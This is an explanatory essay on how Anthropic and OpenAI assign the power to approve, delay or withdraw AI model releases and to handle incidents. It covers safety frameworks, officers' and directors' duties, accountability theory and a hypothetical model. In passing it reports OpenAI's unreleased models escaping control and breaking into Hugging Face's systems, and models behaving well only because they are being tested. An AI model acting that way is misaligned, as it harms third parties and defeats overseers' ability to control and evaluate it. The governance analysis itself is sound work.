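# Choosing and holding to account the people who decide on AI model releases and incidents

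## Release and incident decisions and the people who take them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence test each new model before releasing it to the public. A model is a trained program, like the ones behind the ChatGPT and Claude assistants, that writes text and code and can increasingly operate other software on its own. The test results often make clear whether to release the model. When a model is ready but the evidence about its dangers is ambiguous, a person must decide.

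In February 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which concerns a model's ability to do AI research. If Anthropic had found that it had, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals its makers never intended. Anthropic determined that the model fell short of the threshold, but acknowledged in the same notice that this was hard to establish with confidence. By August OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, would reach the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity, and it moved part of the testing into more isolated environments, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* (2026). The two findings concern different capabilities, so they don't show which company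 was more careful. In both cases the tests did not settle the question, and people inside the company had to decide.

Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the examples that outsiders can examine. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI face the same choices.

### What the decisions contain

A release decision is a decision to make a model available, limit who may use it, delay it or withdraw it. Full release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Limited access restricts the model, or its most dangerous abilities, to chosen customers or testers, an option that OpenAI was weighing for GPT-6.1 Astra in August. Delay keeps a model back until the company has better safeguards or better evidence. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said it was holding Astra back for this reason. Withdrawal removes a model that people already use.

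A public launch usually follows several earlier release decisions. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, in which models run inside sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, in which its employees use a model for practical work; and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Anthropic also has to justify leaving a model in service after launch. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risks of its models and gives its reasons for going ahead.

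An incident decision is a decision to declare, contain, investigate or disclose an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted without authorisation. Declaring an incident means recognising that the event was more than a glitch, and staff who never do so have little reason to contain, investigate or disclose it. Containment means shutting the system down or cutting off its access. To disclose an incident, the company may notify the people harmed and the authorities, and may also publish an account of what happened.

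In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own models, which led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then cut off internet access for the computers that train its most advanced models, extended its monitoring and required stronger evidence that a model behaves well. An incident decision can therefore set the terms of later release decisions. Incident decisions are more urgent, because a release can be delayed a week for another test, but a company can't wait that long to respond when its system has broken into someone else's network.

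### Safety frameworks

Developers have published safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage, Anthropic undertakes to keep filters on dangerous requests, control which trusted users are exempt from them, and maintain a set of security measures. Anthropic describes its framework as voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

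Even with a framework, somebody still has to decide. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it has one staff member make judgement calls on what the policy means. The company can also rewrite the policy, and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the first, according to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This change leaves more to the person who applies the policy, even if that argument is right.

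### The people involved

The people involved in a decision have different decision rights. Some can only advise, some approve, some can veto, and some are only told the outcome.

An executive officer normally has the authority to approve a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares this decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the safety framework. A staff group may advise the officer, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards.

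The board of directors sits above the officers and may delegate a subject to a small committee of its members. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. OpenAI's comparable body is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business.

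Trustees are less involved in the daily work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. They influence the company through those directors, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. An outside reviewer is an expert from another organisation who reads the company's evidence and comments on it but has no veto. Anthropic wants such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to publish their disagreements.

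### How an officer differs from a director

An officer runs part of a company from day to day. A director sits on the board that chooses and supervises the officers. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware's *General Corporation Law* the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Officers have no such power of their own. Under section 142 of that law, their titles and duties come from the bylaws or a board resolution.

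Shareholders cannot bypass the board to replace an officer they dislike. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a majority shareholder relied on a bylaw that purported to allow this. The court struck down the bylaw because it interfered with one of the board's most important functions.

Whether someone is an officer under section 142 depends on the bylaws or a board resolution, not on their job title. Anthropic calls its RSO "a designated member of staff", which leaves open whether the holder is also an officer. Anyone designing such a post would do well to specify this in writing, since the holder's powers and protection may depend on it.

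The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but the officers tend to have more power day to day because they commission the tests, see the results first and oversee the writing of the papers that directors read. At Anthropic, the board ordinarily receives a Risk Report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, so a director who might object learns of the decision after it has been made. Some officers are also directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as both chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei as both president and chairperson of the board.

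### What they owe, and to whom

Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards it. Lumen Learning's textbook defines a fiduciary as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". Care means that they inform themselves and act as a prudent person would in the same position, and loyalty means that they put the company's interests ahead of their own.

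In an ordinary Delaware company, these duties allow directors to consider employees, customers or the public only so far as doing so serves the shareholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it far exceeded what their advisers thought the company was worth.

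A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Courts have barely begun to interpret the directors' duty. The first Delaware decision on it came on July 29, 2026, in a case about the sale of a company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The court held that PBC directors are not bound by the usual rule that directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders.

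The public benefit corporation form gives directors legal room to accept a costly delay to a release for the public's sake, but it gives the public very little power to insist on one. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, a director does not owe a duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the company's public benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic conceded that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders, and gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

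### The three parts of accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into the same steps. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which the word can cover openness, honesty and good conduct in general. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his test fits a company equally well and can be applied to the officers of an AI developer.

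A chief executive gives an account in Bovens's sense only if he is obliged to explain his decisions, so posting his reasons when it suits him does not count. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, and Bovens counts voluntary audits, so the lack of a statute does not disqualify Anthropic's undertaking to publish Risk Reports.

Bovens separates transparency from accountability because published information need not come before a forum, a particular body that scrutinises it. A Risk Report on a website may have thousands of readers without having a forum. A board that receives the report and can question its authors is a forum, and so is an outside reviewer with access to the full text and a right to ask follow-up questions.

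Scholars disagree about whether the third part belongs in the definition, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, dismissal, a veto or public disgrace. They can come from a body other than the one that passed judgement, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it. A reviewer without a veto can therefore still be part of an arrangement that works, provided someone with power is willing to act on their findings.

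A legal power to punish can also fail when it is used. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The case is good evidence that a board may be unable to make a dismissal last, even when it has the legal right to dismiss an officer. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so the case is poor evidence about how boards handle dangerous models.

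### Why the public has a stake

Most companies choose their managers without anyone outside claiming a say. The argument for treating these posts differently begins with the risk to outsiders, who can't avoid it by reading the terms and going elsewhere, as customers can. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's choice of safeguards, but its systems were harmed as a result. The developers also describe the stakes in terms that no ordinary company would use. Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. Such statements do not prove that the danger is so large, and a company may have commercial reasons to advertise its product's power. Still, a company that tells investors this can hardly maintain that the choice of who approves its models is a private matter.

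Outsiders also see little of how these officers use their power, and do not learn which researchers asked for more testing or how often an objection changed a launch. In *The AI control gap*, Vellante (2026) argues that the decision about when there is enough evidence needs independent oversight with enforceable authority. He notes that the accord leading developers signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 provides for outside assessment but creates no public authority that can compel access or impose penalties. Anthropic partly agrees, stating in its policy that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

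The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* raises a serious objection. It argues that federal officials can already stop a release or force a model off the market, with no settled thresholds and no obligation to publish their reasons. It adds that, because people use AI to speak and write, a government with that discretion could punish a company whose models it thought biased. This is a reason not to give the decision to officials who answer to nobody, but the public still has an interest in how the companies' own officers decide. Anthropic has promised to give more of its reasons than Cato finds the executive branch is required to give, though its own board can amend the policy that contains the promise.

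## Allocating the power to approve, delay or stop a release

Anyone who wants to copy or improve on Anthropic's arrangement of two approvers or OpenAI's of a single decider has to decide how many people must agree, what kind of right each holds, what happens when they disagree, and who can reopen a release decision later.

### Kinds of decision right

The weakest right is notification, which obliges the company to tell the holder what it is doing. A board that learns of a release a week beforehand can still ask questions, and an uneasy executive may postpone the launch while answering them. If the board learns of it afterwards, it can only try to undo the release.

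An adviser's influence depends on whether the decision-maker has to wait for the advice. If so, an adviser with no formal power to stop a launch can still delay it by asking for one more study. Otherwise, the decision-maker can ignore an adviser who is slow or inconvenient. A company can strengthen advice without giving the adviser a veto, for instance by requiring the decision-maker to answer the advice in writing or by sending it to the board along with the decision.

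A right to approve and a veto both let a committee stop a release, but they have different effects when the committee does not act. If a model needs the committee's approval, an overworked committee delays the release. If the committee has only a veto, the model is released unless somebody objects in time, so an overworked committee lets through models it has not examined. Requiring approval is safer where the harm could be severe, but the committee needs enough time and staff to review the models.

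Some bodies can also reverse a decision that an officer has already made. This power works best before launch. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still switch it off later, but can't undo harm the model has already caused. Once a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded, so the power to reverse such a release is a poor substitute for the power to approve it beforehand.

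### One signature or two

When one person decides on a release, a board or court knows whom to question. Requiring two signatures creates a risk that each signatory will assume the other has read the difficult parts of what they are signing.

Requiring two officers to approve a release lets fewer unsafe models through but blocks more safe ones. Suppose each officer would wrongly approve one unsafe model in ten and wrongly refuse one safe model in ten. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, the share of unsafe models released falls from 10 to 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). The share of safe models refused rises from 10 to 19 per cent, because either officer can block a release (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

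Real officers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they read the same expert report and work for the same company. If the second officer repeats half of the first one's wrong approvals, five unsafe models in a hundred get through instead of one. If the second always follows the first, the extra signature adds nothing. The value of the RSO's signature therefore depends on whether the RSO has sources of information that the chief executive lacks and is free to disagree with him.

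A company that requires two signatures also needs a rule for when the signatories disagree. It can treat disagreement as a refusal, which gives each signatory a veto. It can send the dispute to the board, whose members may know much less about the model. Or it can let the more senior signatory prevail, which makes the junior one an adviser in practice.

Treating disagreement as a refusal favours caution only while the model is unreleased. If withdrawing a model that the public is already using also takes two signatures, either officer can keep it running by refusing to sign. A company that would rather err on the side of safety should require both officers to approve a release but let either one withdraw the model.

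OpenAI has adopted a cautious default for a different kind of decision, whether to pause an activity after a security alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model in training or testing has probably broken a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, without anyone first having to make the case for stopping.

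### Anthropic's procedure

Section 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) sets out the procedure for Risk Reports. Company specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks staff for comments, especially on weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The policy does not specify which employees must see the draft, but Anthropic commits to giving the complete final report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance.

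The draft and the staff's comments go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the comments. Directors and trustees can therefore learn of objections that the two officers rejected.

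The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. Because it requires a determination by both, the natural reading is that either can refuse, but no clause covers what happens next. The gap is more serious for a model already in service. An RSO who withheld approval could make the company miss the deadline for its next Risk Report, but nothing in the policy would then remove the model from service.

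Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so a launch can also fall between two reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis. Section 3.4 covers only Risk Reports, so the RSO's authority over a launch between reports comes from the general duties of the post.

### The duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer

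Anthropic lists six duties, and adds that there may be others. The RSO must:

1. propose changes to the policy as needed;
2. approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. oversee the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources;
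5. receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken the policy;
6. make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The power to approve is the most visible of these, but reviewing contracts may matter as much. Once Anthropic has promised a partner a model by a certain date, refusing to release it becomes harder. An RSO who sees the contract first can object before that pressure builds.

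The list also gives one person several roles in the same decision. The RSO who approved a launch also interprets the rules that governed it and receives complaints that the launch broke them. Staff can instead complain to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy offers no comparable route for questioning an interpretation. If the RSO reads a threshold too narrowly, an employee can report a breach, but the RSO's reading may determine whether there was one. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its main procedures and does not focus on whether its decisions were right.

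### When rivals' models justify a release

A company may argue that releasing a new model adds little danger because several rival models already on sale could help a criminal just as much. This is called marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision by Anthropic to go ahead with a release, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the chief executive and the RSO.

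This argument is worth taking to a higher level because every developer can point to the others, so all of them can release dangerous models while each correctly says that its own contribution is small. The argument is also convenient for an officer under pressure to launch. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies even partly on a comparison with rivals, it must explain in the report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how far the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

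The policy does not say who decides whether the argument has played "a major role". The RSO settles questions of interpretation, so an officer whose approval might need the board's consent may also decide whether it does. Anthropic could let any one of the bodies concerned require board and trust approval. It already has a similar rule for reports on its most capable models, which must go to outside review if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks the published version leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions.

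OpenAI limits what the same argument can justify. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions are stricter than any Anthropic places on the argument itself. However, the decision stays at the same level of the company, and the people who want to use the exception also decide whether its conditions are met.

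### OpenAI's procedure

The framework covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI defines two thresholds in each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

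OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. If safeguards are necessary, a Safeguards Report covers how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The SAG may then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

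All of this is advice to the chief executive or his designate, who also decides whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision by prolonging the discussion. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The framework sets no conditions on whom the chief executive may designate, so the designate could be a head of product with a launch date to meet.

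The SAG has the final say on only one question, which is whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This could matter for a small update to an existing model, which might otherwise be released without an assessment. The group's other protection is that the Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI has also changed how it organises the people who supply the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and said that its leaders for the three fields all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior staff are responsible for different risks. TNW saw some merit in this, because a central team's warnings can be ignored,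 while specialists who sit with the engineers may get theirs acted on. But no single team sees all the risks, which makes the SAG's overall assessment more important. TNW also pointed out that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down its Astra model in August. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chief executive or a designate made the decision.

OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, rather than thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who approves a deployment, and OpenAI (2026) said when publishing the new document that the older one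 was still the foundation of its approach. The only body it adds is the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for European purposes.

The newer document is more useful on reopening a decision. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If one of these conditions occurs, a director or employee who wants to reopen the decision does not have to prove that it was wrong from the start, because the company has already conceded that its reasons may no longer hold. For models under the European rules, OpenAI has promised to update its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think that its reasons no longer hold.

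### The announced rewrite

OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its announcement, the company said it needed an approach that built on the existing framework and extended beyond it. The announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security at length but did not mention any change in who makes the decisions.

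OpenAI kept using the categories from its April 2025 framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to its announcement of the framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes OpenAI's assessment of two later models, which also relies on the High and Critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI still named the SAG and the Safety and Security Committee as the bodies above its safety reviews. The division of powers from April 2025 therefore appears to remain in force. The November account is looser, however, saying only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, so some safety reviews may not reach the group.

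In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached that level while the company was still rewriting the framework, and OpenAI discussed the safeguards in the post that announced the designation. When a company writes the standard for a level after a model has reached it, the people who want to release that model can influence the test it has to pass.

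OpenAI may also add an earlier decision point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that the company should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Somebody would then have to approve further training as well as release, and the rewritten framework would need to specify who.

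The table compares the rights that the two companies' published rules assign.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Internal specialists | Staff, then the SAG |
| Advise | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The SAG, with outside experts if it wants them |
| Approve | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or his designate |
| Approve when the case rests largely on rivals' models | Board and trust as well | Chief executive or his designate, subject to fixed conditions |
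| Change the framework | Board, on a proposal by the chief executive and RSO, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or his designate, on the SAG's recommendation |

The companies differ as much in how they change their rules as in how they apply them. At Anthropic, a chief executive who wants to change a threshold has to persuade the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose the change and the board to approve it. At OpenAI, a proposed change follows the same path as a release, so the person who decides on releases can also rewrite the framework unless the board intervenes.

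### An invented model with ambiguous biology results

In automated tests, an imaginary model called Heron answers questions about laboratory problems as well as a specialist, but does badly at planning other parts of the work. In a small trial, volunteers with basic scientific training do somewhat better with Heron than without it, though the difference could be due to chance. Most assessors think Heron would be of little use to a beginner who wanted to make a biological weapon. One staff biologist disagrees, and also thinks the filters on dangerous requests are too easy to get around.

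Suppose Anthropic assesses Heron in a Risk Report before launch. The biologist may be one of the specialists who draft it. She can argue for a different conclusion, but the policy does not require the drafters to agree, so her colleagues can finish the report without her. When Anthropic asks for comments, she can put her objection in writing, and it then goes to the chief executive and the RSO with the report. They will then know of the problem, but she cannot stop the release.

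On the natural reading of the policy, Heron does not go out if the RSO accepts the biologist's argument and withholds approval. The chief executive can also refuse. If both approve, the board and the trust receive the biologist's objection with the decision. One director who agrees with her can ask for a meeting, but a board ordinarily acts by majority.

The outcome may depend on how the company defends the release. If the company argues in its report that Heron gives a beginner no significant help, the two officers can approve the release alone. If it concedes that Heron gives significant help but argues mainly that rival models do too, the board and the trust must also approve, and either can block the release by declining. The biologist therefore has a reason to press the drafters on which argument they are making.

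She could also report a breach of the policy, for example if someone had removed her comments from the file. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect her from retaliation, and promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. It does not promise to suspend the launch while it investigates.

At OpenAI, Heron's mixed scores go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The test is whether the model gives beginners meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so the help that a rival's newer model offers does not count in Heron's favour at this stage. The SAG can ask for a larger trial. If the results remain ambiguous, OpenAI may treat Heron as having crossed the threshold, as it has done with some models when it could not rule this out. The SAG would then consider the filters and could find them insufficient.

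Suppose the biologist is a member of the SAG. She can't stop Heron, because the chair makes any final decision for the group. Even if she were the chair, she could send the model back for more tests, but the chief executive could go ahead without waiting. Only he or his designate can stop Heron with a single decision. If he approves it, she can raise her concerns through the company's procedure, and the board can reverse his decision.

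Neither company gives her a right to stop the release, and giving every expert a veto would block too many safe models. If 50 specialists each had a veto and each mistakenly objected to a safe model one time in fifty, they would block about 64 per cent of safe launches, assuming they judged independently. A right to suspend a launch briefly would be much less disruptive. If a specialist on the assessment team objected in writing, the company could hold Heron back for two weeks while two or three directors heard from her and the RSO.

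## Appointing, protecting and removing the officers

A Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a model, but the refusal achieves little if the chief executive can immediately replace the officer with someone more agreeable. Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more about what their safety officers do than about how the companies appoint or remove them.

### The post at Anthropic

Anthropic committed to appointing an RSO in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, and kept the commitment in the next three versions, as GovAI notes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024, when Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would succeed him. Kaplan, also a co-founder, was still chief science officer in October 2026, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, but this does not show whether he was still the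 RSO.

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and lists the post's duties. It specifies who hears complaints about the RSO's conduct, but not who appoints or dismisses the RSO. It also sets no qualifications or term and provides no deputy. By contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's share prospectus.

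If the RSO is an ordinary employee, California law by default allows the company to dismiss them without giving a reason. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report a breach of the policy. But an RSO who declines to approve a model has not reported a breach, so the promise may not apply.

Kaplan's position as a founder and large shareholder has given him another kind of protection. He owns about 242.4 million shares, slightly more than Dario Amodei's 240.6 million, and is one of the seven founders who together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes do not entitle him to remain RSO, but a chief executive would hesitate to dismiss a colleague in that position. A successor hired from outside would have the same duties without this protection, and Anthropic could appoint one without changing its policy.

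### The posts at OpenAI

OpenAI divides the work among several posts and has changed the people in them more often. In 2023 it created a Preparedness team to assess whether its models could cause severe harm, and put Aleksander Madry of MIT in charge. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company moved him to a different role in its research organisation the following year. His new job concerned AI reasoning, and other researchers in the department left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

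By April 2025 Sandhini Agarwal was leading OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A company spokesperson told Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, that she had led it for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so closed off, even inside the company, that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

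OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, at a salary of $550,000 plus equity. On February 4, 2026, Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had taken the job. Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, and before that was a product manager at Google DeepMind. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met and planned to work with him on changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

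Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees went to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

The larger reorganisation came in July. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety. OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety. By August 18 the company was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim".

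That day OpenAI also denied the Financial Times report, relayed by TNW, that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. Both sides accept that the different risks have separate leaders, but they dispute whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that, as Engadget understood it, the only change was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

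If Engadget is right, the person Altman hired in February to lead OpenAI's preparations for severe risks was no longer leading them about six months later. None of these accounts explains why, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for objecting to a release, but better evidence that the post offers no job security. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune (2024) that staff who worked mainly on the safety of highly capable AI were "increasingly marginalized". The later changes fit his complaint, but also fit ordinary turnover at a company that reorganises often.

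### Whether safety staff belong inside research

According to Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer argued for integrating safety work with research when the company reorganised in July. One good reason to do so is that many safeguards depend on how engineers train a model, and a separate team that first examines the finished model can only ask for repairs. Models can also be dangerous before release, as when OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Safety staff who work beside researchers are more likely to see early warning signs and to know which proposed fix would work.

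The case against making one vice president responsible for both research and safety concerns what happens when the two groups disagree. She decides which projects get staff and computing time, and has a say in the careers of the people who might object. She can settle a dispute in good faith before the chief executive hears of it, because settling disputes between her teams is part of her job. The Safety Advisory Group would then receive an agreed account of the risks that left out the disagreement.

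OpenAI held back its Astra model in August, a month after the reorganisation, so a costly delay is still possible under the new structure. But the company had just lost control of some of its models and would have been cautious under almost any structure. A harder test would be an objection to a popular product when nothing had recently gone wrong.

The two arguments apply to different jobs. People who build safeguards need to work alongside the engineers, while the person who judges whether the safeguards are good enough needs to report separately to the board. A developer can have both if it leaves its specialists in the research division and sets up a small office outside that division, with the right to see the raw test results and commission its own tests. Anthropic has not made this separation either. When it chose Kaplan as RSO, it made its chief science officer responsible for checking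 the company's models. He was unusually well placed to understand the evidence, but he also had a leading part in the research he was judging.

### Writing down the powers

Whoever designs the post should settle its powers first, because these determine what the holder needs to know and how much protection to give them. An adviser the company can ignore needs less protection than an officer who can stop a launch.

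Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests writing down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes, and who can override it. He would require the person who overrides a pause to be named and to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive could not go ahead first and explain later. Anthropic gives its RSO the power to approve relevant decisions, but its policy has no such rule for overrides.

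Sharma also wants the company to budget for delay. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer would work out how a 90-day postponement would affect computing bills, promises to customers, cash and staff pay. The 90 days are a stress test, not a recommended waiting time. Planning for delay also helps to protect the officer responsible for a postponement. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, everyone with a stake in the company has a reason to want that officer removed, whatever the rules on dismissal.

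Making the RSO an officer in the legal sense would help with the later steps too, because the bylaws or the board would then determine how the company chooses the RSO and how long the RSO serves. A short board resolution could take both decisions away from the chief executive.

### Qualifications and the Qualified Person

Anthropic sets written qualifications for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and should know how the results can be misleading, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Anthropic publishes no equivalent qualifications for the RSO, who approves the reports. The simplest improvement would be to require the same expertise of the RSO.

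European medicines law is much more exact. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies each batch of medicine. Candidates normally need to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or one of two related fields. The course must cover set subjects, including toxicology and microbiology. Candidates also need two years' practical experience with an authorised manufacturer, or less if their course lasted longer.

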